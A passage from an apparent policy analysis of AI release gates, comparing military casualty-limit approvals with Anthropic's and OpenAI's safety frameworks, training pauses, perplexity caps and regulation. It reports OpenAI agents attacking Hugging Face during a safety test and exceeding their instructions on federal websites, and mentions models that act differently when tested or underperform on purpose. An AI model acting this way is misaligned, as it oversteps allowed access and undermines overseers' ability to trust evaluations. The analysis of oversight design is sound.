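The modellers reply that numbers are useful partly because they can be proved wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from some kind of cyberattack and the damage stays level, reviewers know the model needs correcting. As Murray and colleagues argue, it is much harder to refute a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage. Numbers also help experts see exactly where they disagree, since two people who both call a risk "severe" may have very different estimates of the number of attackers.

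Numbers can also help a developer choose safeguards, even when the total is very uncertain. In the worked example, a safeguard that stops half of the attempts would halve the added deaths, whether the total is 40, 400 or 4,000. The developer doesn't need to know which total is right to see that this safeguard does more than one that stops a tenth of the attempts. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different totals for the damage but show the same measures reducing it most.

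The sceptics are right that a single figure shouldn't decide who approves a release, but their suggestion that describing the harm in words avoids the problem is less convincing. Two executives could agree that a model gives "meaningful uplift" without noticing that one means a rise of 0.02 points and the other a rise of 2 points.

Participants in the workshop thought that many current estimates are lower bounds, because modellers can cover only some of the ways people might misuse an AI model. A lower bound above the limit is a good reason to send a decision to someone more senior, but a model may still be unsafe when its estimate is below the limit.

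### How releasing a model differs from ordering a strike

Militaries carry out enough air strikes to compare their casualty estimates with the results, but catastrophes are too rare for that. The worked example has 100 attempts in five years. If the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.02 percentage points, there is a 98 percent chance that it causes no additional success in that time. That chance falls to 82 percent if the rise is 0.2 points and 13 percent if it is 2 points. Five years without an additional success would therefore be evidence against the 2-point estimate but would barely help anyone choose between the other two.

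This weakens the case for numbers, especially for biological attacks. It matters less for common cybercrime, which has many incidents, although victims often keep them quiet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that older industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, which isn't an option if the first accident is irreversible. The case for senior approval is, if anything, stronger, because someone has to take responsibility for relying on a formula that nobody can check against a track record.

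A commander chooses the target, but an AI developer has to predict what strangers will do with its model and how well their targets will defend themselves. That makes the harm much harder to quantify, particularly for a company working alone. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence on possible attackers.

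It also weakens the case for relying on senior people within the company. A general who doubts an estimate can order another day of surveillance, but a chief executive has no comparable way to find out how many groups are trying to make a biological weapon. An approver with access to government intelligence would be in a better position.

A commander who learns that an estimate was wrong can't undo the strike but can cancel the next one. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can similarly tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, permanently removes that option. For that reason, METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials applies only to releases that a company can at least partly reverse.

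In the worked example, a model adds 200 expected deaths if the company withdraws it after six months, and 4,000 if it stays in circulation for ten years and nothing else changes. An estimate for an irreversible release therefore has to cover many years, and it is less reliable because attackers and defenders will both adapt during that time. But irreversibility also strengthens the case for senior approval before the release, since nobody will be able to correct the decision later.

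The last difference is that an AI company earns revenue from a release and may lose customers to a competitor if it waits. Commanders have their own reasons to want a strike to go ahead, but they don't make money from it. This weakens the case for numbers that the company produces itself. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company can use the uncertainty in an estimate to get the result it wants and make that result look scientific. To make this harder, they suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge a single stage of an attack.

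The profit motive also weakens the case for senior approval within the company. Senior executives answer for revenue as well as safety, and the chief executive may have more to lose from a delay than anyone who worked on the estimate.

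## Have AI labs' limits held under pressure?

In 2025 and 2026 AI companies delayed training, restricted models and added safeguards while competitors were close behind, sometimes when no written rule required it. They also rewrote some of their rules. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which no publicly known model had yet tested.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

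Competition was the most predictable pressure on a promise to pause, so giving up the promise because of competition makes sense only if pausing alone would do little good. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, defended that view with illustrative figures. In the commenter's example, things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly and a 60 percent chance if someone else does. If Anthropic stops and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

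The calculation assumes that a pause at Anthropic would not change what its rivals do. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that rivals often copy the company's responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell them why they chose Anthropic. If so, some might also copy a pause. Amodei answers that a leading company has more influence, so rivals would be less likely to copy Anthropic if it fell behind. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That makes the decision depend on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the old rule tied it to a described ability and a missing safeguard.

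In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as people who want AI to develop faster. The range of signatories shows how widely people distrusted the company, but it isn't evidence about whether the old rule would have worked.

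OpenAI has kept its promise to halt work on "Critical" models, but its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI does not appear to have used this exception.

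Anthropic also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which includes a promise to delay a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly well ahead. Under both policies, how careful a company must be depends partly on how careful the others are. But a commander's duty of proportionality still applies even if the enemy ignores it or officials raise the casualty cutoff. AI thresholds have much less law behind them, so a change in policy removes more of the restraint.

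Frequent revisions also make it harder to hold a company to its commitments. Anthropic published four versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2025, then five between late February and early July 2026. Some changes clarified a rule, and Anthropic announces its changes, whereas many American casualty limits became public only through anonymous officials or declassified inquiries. But it isn't public whether any model was about to trigger the old promise, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic changed a rule it thought was unwise or one that was about to become burdensome.

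### Decisions made in doubt

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule that out. In the military's practice, by contrast, a strike did not go to a higher approver solely because the casualty estimate was in doubt.

The precaution was also relatively easy to take, since Anthropic could add the safeguards and still release the model. A lab will find it harder to act on doubt when the only safe response is to delay the release.

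By early 2026, many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had become too easy for its models. The company relied partly on a survey of its own staff when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research. People who work with a model every day may notice weaknesses that a test misses, but they work for the company that wants to release it, and outsiders can't check their opinions by rerunning a test. Anthropic trusted the judgement of people close to the work, much as General Austin relied on Gersten.

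METR expects the measurement problem to get worse. In its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models have reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set.

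At that rate, doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year. If a model can do 27-hour tasks now, its successor a year later would do 270-hour tasks, or nearly seven working weeks. Testers would have to pay skilled people to spend weeks on each task to measure how long it takes a person, and companies would probably have released newer models by the time they finished. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

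OpenAI warned about Astra in August 2026 after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, according to ANI's *OpenAI Warns Astra Model May Hit Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company monitored the model more closely, tightened security, paused some internal activities and planned further tests with government agencies and AI safety organisations. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) described the company as slowing the model down.

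OpenAI delayed the model only briefly, launching it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September, no more than five weeks after the warning, even though it had by then concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. Demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month service, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

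OpenAI may have followed its own rules in releasing the model, because its framework permits releasing a Critical model once adequate safeguards are in place. Five weeks may have been enough to build them, or OpenAI may have accepted weaker ones because it wanted to launch. The published dates fit either explanation, and there is too little public evidence to tell whether OpenAI kept to its safeguard standard.

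### Models and training runs that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. A review by the research group Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

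Restricting the model lost Anthropic some sales for about two months and gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use a similar model. Yet none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's current policy covers cyberattacks, so the restriction depended on executives' judgement. Different executives could have released the model to everyone without crossing a threshold. The American commanders who chose not to strike the seven ISIS headquarters buildings in Raqqa also used their own judgement, but they had a legal duty to weigh civilian harm.

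In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during what was supposed to be a safety test. OpenAI cited this attack and the early evidence about Astra as its reasons for slowing development. Liu Xiaojie reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and use tools. Some of this training had resumed by 19 August, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

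OpenAI also introduced a new monitoring system, which is designed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. The company estimates that monitoring requires about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The slowdown also came at a difficult time financially. OpenAI's revenue had grown 18 percent in the second quarter, which disappointed some investors, and its quarterly operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

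In late September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case the agents found developer keys for government data at the Department of Education. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. The incidents happened in the summer, so they don't show that the safeguards announced in August had failed.

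OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This condition doesn't specify who must be confident or what evidence would be enough, so it is as vague as the framework's promise to reduce risks "sufficiently". The pause also came after something had gone wrong, just as the American changes in tactics came after the Mosul strike. An incident is a good reason to stop, but a gate is meant to be applied before one happens.

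Anthropic said its next delay did not follow an incident. Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted more time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

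Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that he and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

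Both can be right because they measure different things. The delay may set Anthropic back six weeks in its race with other companies. But its researchers keep looking for better methods in that time, so the next model may start later but improve faster.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it to develop its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei wants a law requiring perhaps 60 to 90 days.

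| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median estimates with wide uncertainty. They assume that developers keep waiting throughout a period of rapid progress, and that the longer wait applies to every small improvement in a model. The wait has a larger effect than a single late start because it recurs with each new model. Even so, Lifland thinks 60 to 90 days is too short, and would prefer a pause in AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

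Outsiders can't easily check any of these delays. Another LessWrong reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Liu reports similar doubts about OpenAI, including a suggestion that companies could blame safety for pauses in training runs that were going badly. A third reader replied that a false claim would be a serious risk for Anthropic because an employee might expose it. In Syria, Air Force lawyers could compare a strike cell's log with drone footage, but the public has no comparable evidence about a training run. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who could provide some of that evidence.

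Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice because of circumstances. The same description fits what is known about OpenAI.

There is much less public evidence about whether Google DeepMind's limits have held. There appears to be no public account of the company postponing a training run or withholding a finished model for safety reasons. According to Semafor, its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

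### Does any company publish refused requests?

No leading developer appears to publish a list of the releases or training runs its approvers refused, so the public learns about a refusal when a company chooses to announce it. OpenAI also doesn't appear to report how often its leadership rejects its Safety Advisory Group's advice.

The AI record is incomplete in a different way from the military one. Moseley reported more than 50 requests and no refusals, while AI companies announce delays and rarely mention decisions that went through without difficulty. If a company has announced three delays, readers can't tell whether they came from six serious decisions, which would suggest a demanding approver, or from 300, which would suggest one who almost always agrees.

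The announcements, unlike the accounts of Rumsfeld and Austin, include cases in which work stopped. They don't show whether an approver refused a request or staff withdrew a plan first.

### A limit based on predicting text

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The usual calculation is:

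**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token)**

Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed log-perplexity until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" between roughly 0.68 and 0.70. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50 percent would have a log-perplexity of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

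A perplexity limit restricts general ability, so it could also slow capabilities that thresholds for biological weapons or cyberattacks don't cover. Pachocki says that he doesn't know what the next capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. A perplexity limit also leaves less room for judgement than a casualty estimate, because two people who run the same model on the same text should get the same perplexity.

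In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own figures and offering to collaborate. He considers the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It covers only pretraining, and a developer can make a model far more capable afterwards through reinforcement learning.

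OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity), but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

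Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, he found that those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best models overall (range 35 to 75 percent). If the best models gained 20 points a year, a cap would still allow a gain of about 10 (range 7 to 15). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Progress could also be faster under a real cap, because developers would move researchers and computing power to work the cap didn't restrict.

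Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. A company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 would report 0.56 and seem much closer to a dangerous level. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, if the companies also tested their models on the same text.

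A company could also make its model worse at predicting text in some way that hardly matters. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Suppose the minimum allowed loss is 0.70 and a new model scores 0.69. If one token in 1,000 contains a Z, training the model to treat those tokens as almost impossible might add 20 to the loss on each. The average would rise by 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02, to 0.71, which would bring the model within the limit while leaving it nearly as capable as before.

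This trick would be deliberate and fairly easy for an inspector to notice. Moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning would be harder to police, because it is a normal way to improve a model. This shift resembles what the strike cell in Syria reportedly did when it labelled its strikes as self-defence.

Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as part of a wider set of controls. They consider it harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it at least involves a concrete measurement. Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. No developer appears to have committed to a particular figure yet.

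## What rules would make an AI risk gate harder to game?

Many of the faults in the military's casualty limits came from how officials wrote the rules, so an AI developer could avoid those faults by writing its own rules differently. Each change has drawbacks, and staff who want approval could get around most of the changes.

### Let the number choose the approver

Several Israeli officers said their army treated any strike under the limit as permitted, without weighing each case. An AI developer can guard against this with a rule that a risk estimate determines only who decides on a release. A low estimate would send the decision to a safety officer, who would still have to explain in writing why the remaining risk was worth accepting. This would take time even for models that look harmless, and a busy officer could reuse the same explanation, so someone else should read a sample. Anthropic's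 policy already works roughly like this, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have to judge a written report regardless of the test scores.

The US military has a more elaborate version for its own equipment. MIL-STD-882E is the Defense Department's standard for judging the danger that aircraft, vehicles and other systems pose to their crews and to people nearby. The current edition dates from September 2023 and also covers hazards from AI and autonomous functions, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing. Engineers give each hazard one of four severities and one of five probabilities, then look up the combination in a matrix. Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, show which probabilities put a hazard at each risk level:

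| Severity of the hazard | High risk if | Serious risk if | Medium risk if | Low risk if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | frequent, probable or occasional | remote | improbable | never |
| Critical | frequent or probable | occasional | remote or improbable | never |
| Marginal | never | frequent or probable | occasional or rarer | never |
| Negligible | never | never | frequent or probable | occasional or rarer |

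Engineers shorten each combination to a code, so a catastrophic hazard (1) with a remote probability (D) is 1D. The risk level determines who may accept the risk. According to NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), a programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks, the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, can accept Serious risks, and the head of acquisition for the whole service can accept High risks. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must also agree. The representative must be equal in rank to the official accepting the risk; for example, both might be generals (NDIA, 2015).

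An AI developer could use such a matrix without precise forecasts, because engineers who lack data can describe the probability in words. The developer would have to extend the severity scale, since the top category starts at a single death. It would also need someone to represent the public, which would bear most of the risk. No leading developer appears to give such a person a veto. Staff could still move a catastrophic risk down a tier by calling it "remote" instead of "occasional", and that label is hard to disprove when there is little data.

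### What happened to the Osprey's accepted risks

The most detailed public audits of this scheme in practice concern the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Four crashes since 2022 have killed 20 service members. In December 2025, the Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published reviews.

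Engineers had recorded many of the V-22 Osprey's dangers in a database. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that known risks had catastrophic results in five of the aircraft's 12 most serious accidents over four years. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) found that 28 risks were unresolved, with a median age of about nine years, and that no one was clearly responsible for making sure they were dealt with.

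One was a clutch fault that sent a surge of power through the aircraft. Crews first saw it in 2010, and the programme rated it 1D, a Serious risk. According to The Air Current, an aviation news site, the programme took no effective measures against the worst outcome until 2023. By then the fault had caused a crash that killed five Marines.

The codes could also hide progress. In 2024 engineers estimated that cleaner steel would cut one kind of gear failure by 85 percent, but the risk would still be coded 1D because that category is so wide.

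NAVAIR says its review confirmed that the Osprey is airworthy under existing controls, and that the services are carrying out its 32 recommendations. The GAO's recommendations were still open in July 2026. SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) objects that the GAO put too much weight on formal lists of hazards and too little on overworked mechanics and inexperienced crews. The GAO's later testimony partly supports this objection, since it attributed 138 of 242 reported accident causes to human error and 73 to failures of parts. But the GAO's first recommendation does call for the programme to include maintenance and operating risks.

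These audits show that an official with the proper authority can accept a risk and leave it in place for a decade. They don't show that the standard fails elsewhere, because they cover only the Osprey, which was scrutinised because of its crashes. An AI developer could require each approval to name someone responsible for reducing the risk and a date when the approval expires. The developer would then have to review old models as well as new ones, and busy executives might renew approvals automatically. The Navy has adopted a milder version, in which programme executive officers review all open risks every year.

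### Use the upper end of the estimate

Under the casualty limits, an estimate based on an old photograph counted the same as one based on continuous surveillance. A developer could account for uncertainty by comparing the upper end of its range with the limit. In the earlier invented example, a new model would add between 40 and 4,000 expected deaths a year, with a best estimate of 400. The chief executive, who is the middle tier, can approve up to 1,000, so the decision would go to the chief executive if the developer used its best estimate and to the board, the top tier, if it used the upper end.

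The developer would have to define the upper end of the range in advance, for instance as the figure that forecasters give a 5 percent chance of being too low. Staff could still keep a decision away from the board by choosing forecasters who give narrow ranges. OpenAI has part of this rule, since testers may have to assume a cautious upper limit when a model seems to underperform on purpose. The EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin, but neither policy requires a more senior person to make the decision when the range is wide.

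One objection is that nearly every request would go to the board. If the upper end of the range is usually ten times the best estimate, any model with a best estimate above 100 deaths would go there. The directors might soon approve every request, as General Austin reportedly did.

Raising all the limits tenfold would relieve the board. But if every range were equally wide, this would sort models exactly as the best estimates did under the old limits. It makes a difference only when the evidence for some models is better than for others:

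| Model | Best estimate | Upper end | Approver by best estimate | Approver by upper end | Approver by upper end, limits ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well tested | 400 | 800 | Chief executive | Chief executive | Safety officer |
| Poorly tested | 400 | 4,000 | Chief executive | Board | Chief executive |

The higher limits still reward better evidence, but they let a safety officer approve a model with a best estimate of 400 deaths a year, which would be very hard to defend.

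A better rule would keep the limits and let staff lower the upper end of the estimate before they ask for approval. A safeguard that stopped three-quarters of attempted attacks would cut it from 4,000 to 1,000, within the chief executive's limit. That would be a real precaution, like moving a strike to a quieter hour. However, staff would have a reason to exaggerate how well the safeguard works, so people outside the release team should test it.

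AI developers also make far fewer major decisions than a military at war. Anthropic's board, for example, could examine in depth each of the two to four Risk Reports the company issues a year. The objection is stronger for small updates and internal uses, which could number in the hundreds. The board could approve a class of these under written conditions and have a lower tier check that each case meets them, as long as the permission expires.

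This makes the upper-end rule workable, but even a board that sees only two cases a year can become a formality if everything it knows about them comes from the executives who want approval.

### Separate the estimate from the people who want approval

In Syria, the strike cell reportedly asked for a different analyst when the first refused to report weapons that weren't there. To prevent similar pressure, an AI developer could have its evaluators report to the board and bar the release team from choosing them or setting their pay. The developer would need to hire more specialists, who might know less about the model than the people who built it. The release team could still weaken the evaluation by handing over the model too late for proper testing.

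The EU's Code already calls for some separation of this kind among a company's executives. Amodei would go further and put some of the work outside the company. His November 2026 proposals for legislation, which Lifland quotes at length, would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally;
- testing by government agencies or by organisations they license;
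- embedded evaluators, who could check whether safety controls are adequate and work as the company describes.

Amodei would also let the government block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This would add a level of approval above the company's board. The government would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Because the science of risk assessment is still poor, Lifland expects disputed judgement calls, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

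Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan, that the embedded evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors. Their access would make it harder for a company to show them only a finished report. It would also let more people see the company's secrets, and evaluators who worked beside the same staff for years might become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn how the company works.

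### Send exemptions up a tier

The American task force in Syria reportedly avoided the stricter checks by calling most of its strikes self-defence. An AI company could require anyone who wants to skip the full tests to get permission from someone more senior than the person who would approve a fully tested model. For example, if the safety officer normally approves small releases, only the chief executive could exempt one from the full tests.

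This would slow down urgent repairs, where an exemption is most useful. A company could let staff immediately install changes that only add restrictions, and have the senior person review them within a week.

Staff could avoid the rule by splitting a large update into small ones that each count as minor. The company should therefore measure each change from the last fully tested model, not from the last release. As with uplift, a fixed baseline would show how small changes add up. Anthropic's promise to publish a new analysis for significantly more capable models partly addresses this problem. No leading developer appears to require more senior approval for an exemption itself.

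Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help develop its successors, and a government agency could extend it. This rule has a similar weakness. Anthropic's own 14-day version lets safety and security work continue during the wait. Some research makes models both safer and more capable, so a team could label such a project as safety work to keep it going. Embedded evaluators could check a sample of the projects labeled this way.

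In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Häggström mainly objects that a 14-day wait is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, compared with 360 to 540 days under the proposed law.

### Cap the total

Israel's limit of 20 civilians per strike did not cap the total, and the army removed its daily cap after two days. The Osprey's risks also accumulated. The Air Current reports that 12 open risks were coded 1D, meaning each could be expected at least once in a million flight hours. If each occurred exactly that often, one of the 12 would occur about every 83,000 hours. The Navy did not regularly revisit this accumulated risk.

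A developer could set a yearly limit on the expected deaths from all its models combined. Suppose the limit is 1,000, and a safety officer can approve any model that adds no more than 100. Eleven models that each add 90 come to 990. A twelfth would bring the total to 1,080, so it would go to the board even though it is no more dangerous than the others.

The sum would be rough, because the estimates are uncertain and two models may help the same attacker. Staff could also treat any unused part of the total as an allowance. If every company had its own cap, the combined risk would still grow with the number of companies, so only a government could cap the whole industry. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its released models together, but no leading developer appears to have a numerical cap on the combined harm from its models.

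### Keep a log and check the predictions

A developer could log requests that were changed or withdrawn as well as those that were approved. A log like this would have shown whether Rumsfeld's approvals were a formality. The developer could also publish the number of requests, changes and refusals each year, and let outside evaluators read the details.

The paperwork would take little effort, but a record of executives knowingly accepting a risk could be expensive in a lawsuit. Staff might therefore settle the difficult questions in conversation and write down only a polished first estimate. Embedded evaluators might notice this, because they could attend the early meetings. The military equipment standard requires keeping a record of each accepted risk for as long as the system exists. No leading AI developer appears to publish such a log.

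The log would also let the company compare predictions with outcomes, which the Pentagon apparently never did systematically for its casualty estimates. Catastrophes are too rare for this comparison, but staff could predict more frequent events, such as how long outsiders will take to break a new safeguard or how many accounts the company will ban for misuse. Staff could look accurate by choosing easy questions, so outsiders should choose some of the questions. Realistic trials of what people can do with a model would be a better check, though they are slow and expensive.

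The assumptions behind a risk total need checking as much as the total itself. The Air Current's *Flawed metal & failed communication* found that Osprey safety assessments assumed pilots would land promptly after a warning of metal fragments in the gearbox oil. But pilots had considerable discretion, and few people outside the programme office saw the assessments. An AI developer might similarly assume that its customers will monitor how people use a model, without telling the customers. Jackson and colleagues list tracking such assumptions as an open problem in the field, but a company could start by naming someone to check each one.

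### Make a limit harder to change than to apply

Gersten could get a higher casualty limit by telephone, and Anthropic removed its own promise to pause. A better rule would require more senior approval to loosen a limit than to apply it. If the chief executive applies the limit, the board would have to approve any loosening, and if the board applies it, an outside body would have to approve. The looser limit would take effect only after a delay and would not cover any model already in testing.

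A company would then be slower to correct a threshold that turned out to be too strict, though it could still tighten one immediately. Executives might also change a definition or a test instead of the limit, so the rule has to cover those too. The military standard, as quoted by AcqNotes, partly does this by requiring a programme to get formal approval to use its own definitions or a different matrix.

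Anthropic partly follows this rule, because its board approves changes to the policy while two executives make most decisions under it. But when a case rests on marginal risk, the board helps apply the same policy it can change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies log their policy changes publicly and give reasons for them, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise.

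A limit set by law is harder still for a company to loosen. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says he wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. So far, the companies have signed only a voluntary accord, at the White House on 29 September. On 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that no new laws had followed Amodei's first appeal.

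### Would the rules protect the biggest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", by which he means that startups can't. If testing and evaluators cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 50 percent for one with $20 million.

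Parekh describes the plan as applying only to companies at or near the frontier, which answers much of this objection. But a law must define the frontier. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for setting the threshold at models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his warning that this would eventually include most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross a fixed threshold each year.

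A threshold that moved with the leading models would spare startups, but a model doesn't become safe because others have overtaken it. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and alter. A law could instead cover any model that shows a specified dangerous ability in a short test, which the government could pay for. Small companies would then face the larger costs only if their models showed that ability, though the choice of test would be disputed.

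Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval system. Liability gives every company a reason to be careful without requiring permission for each release. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and would still let companies be sued if they complied with safety laws. Amodei has the better argument about catastrophes, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets, and a court can act only after the harm.

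Karpf (2026) makes the opposite criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioning whether the industry should police itself at all. Responding to Amodei's September essay, Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason for someone else to write the definitions and choose the evaluators, but a weaker reason to reject outside testing, because that testing would also make it harder for Anthropic to approve its own models.

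Sacks's objection about cost applies mainly to outside testing and embedded evaluators. A company with ten employees could cheaply keep a log, send exemptions to its founder and require its investors' consent to loosen a limit. It would find it much harder to separate the people who estimate the risk from the people who want the release, because they may be the same engineers.
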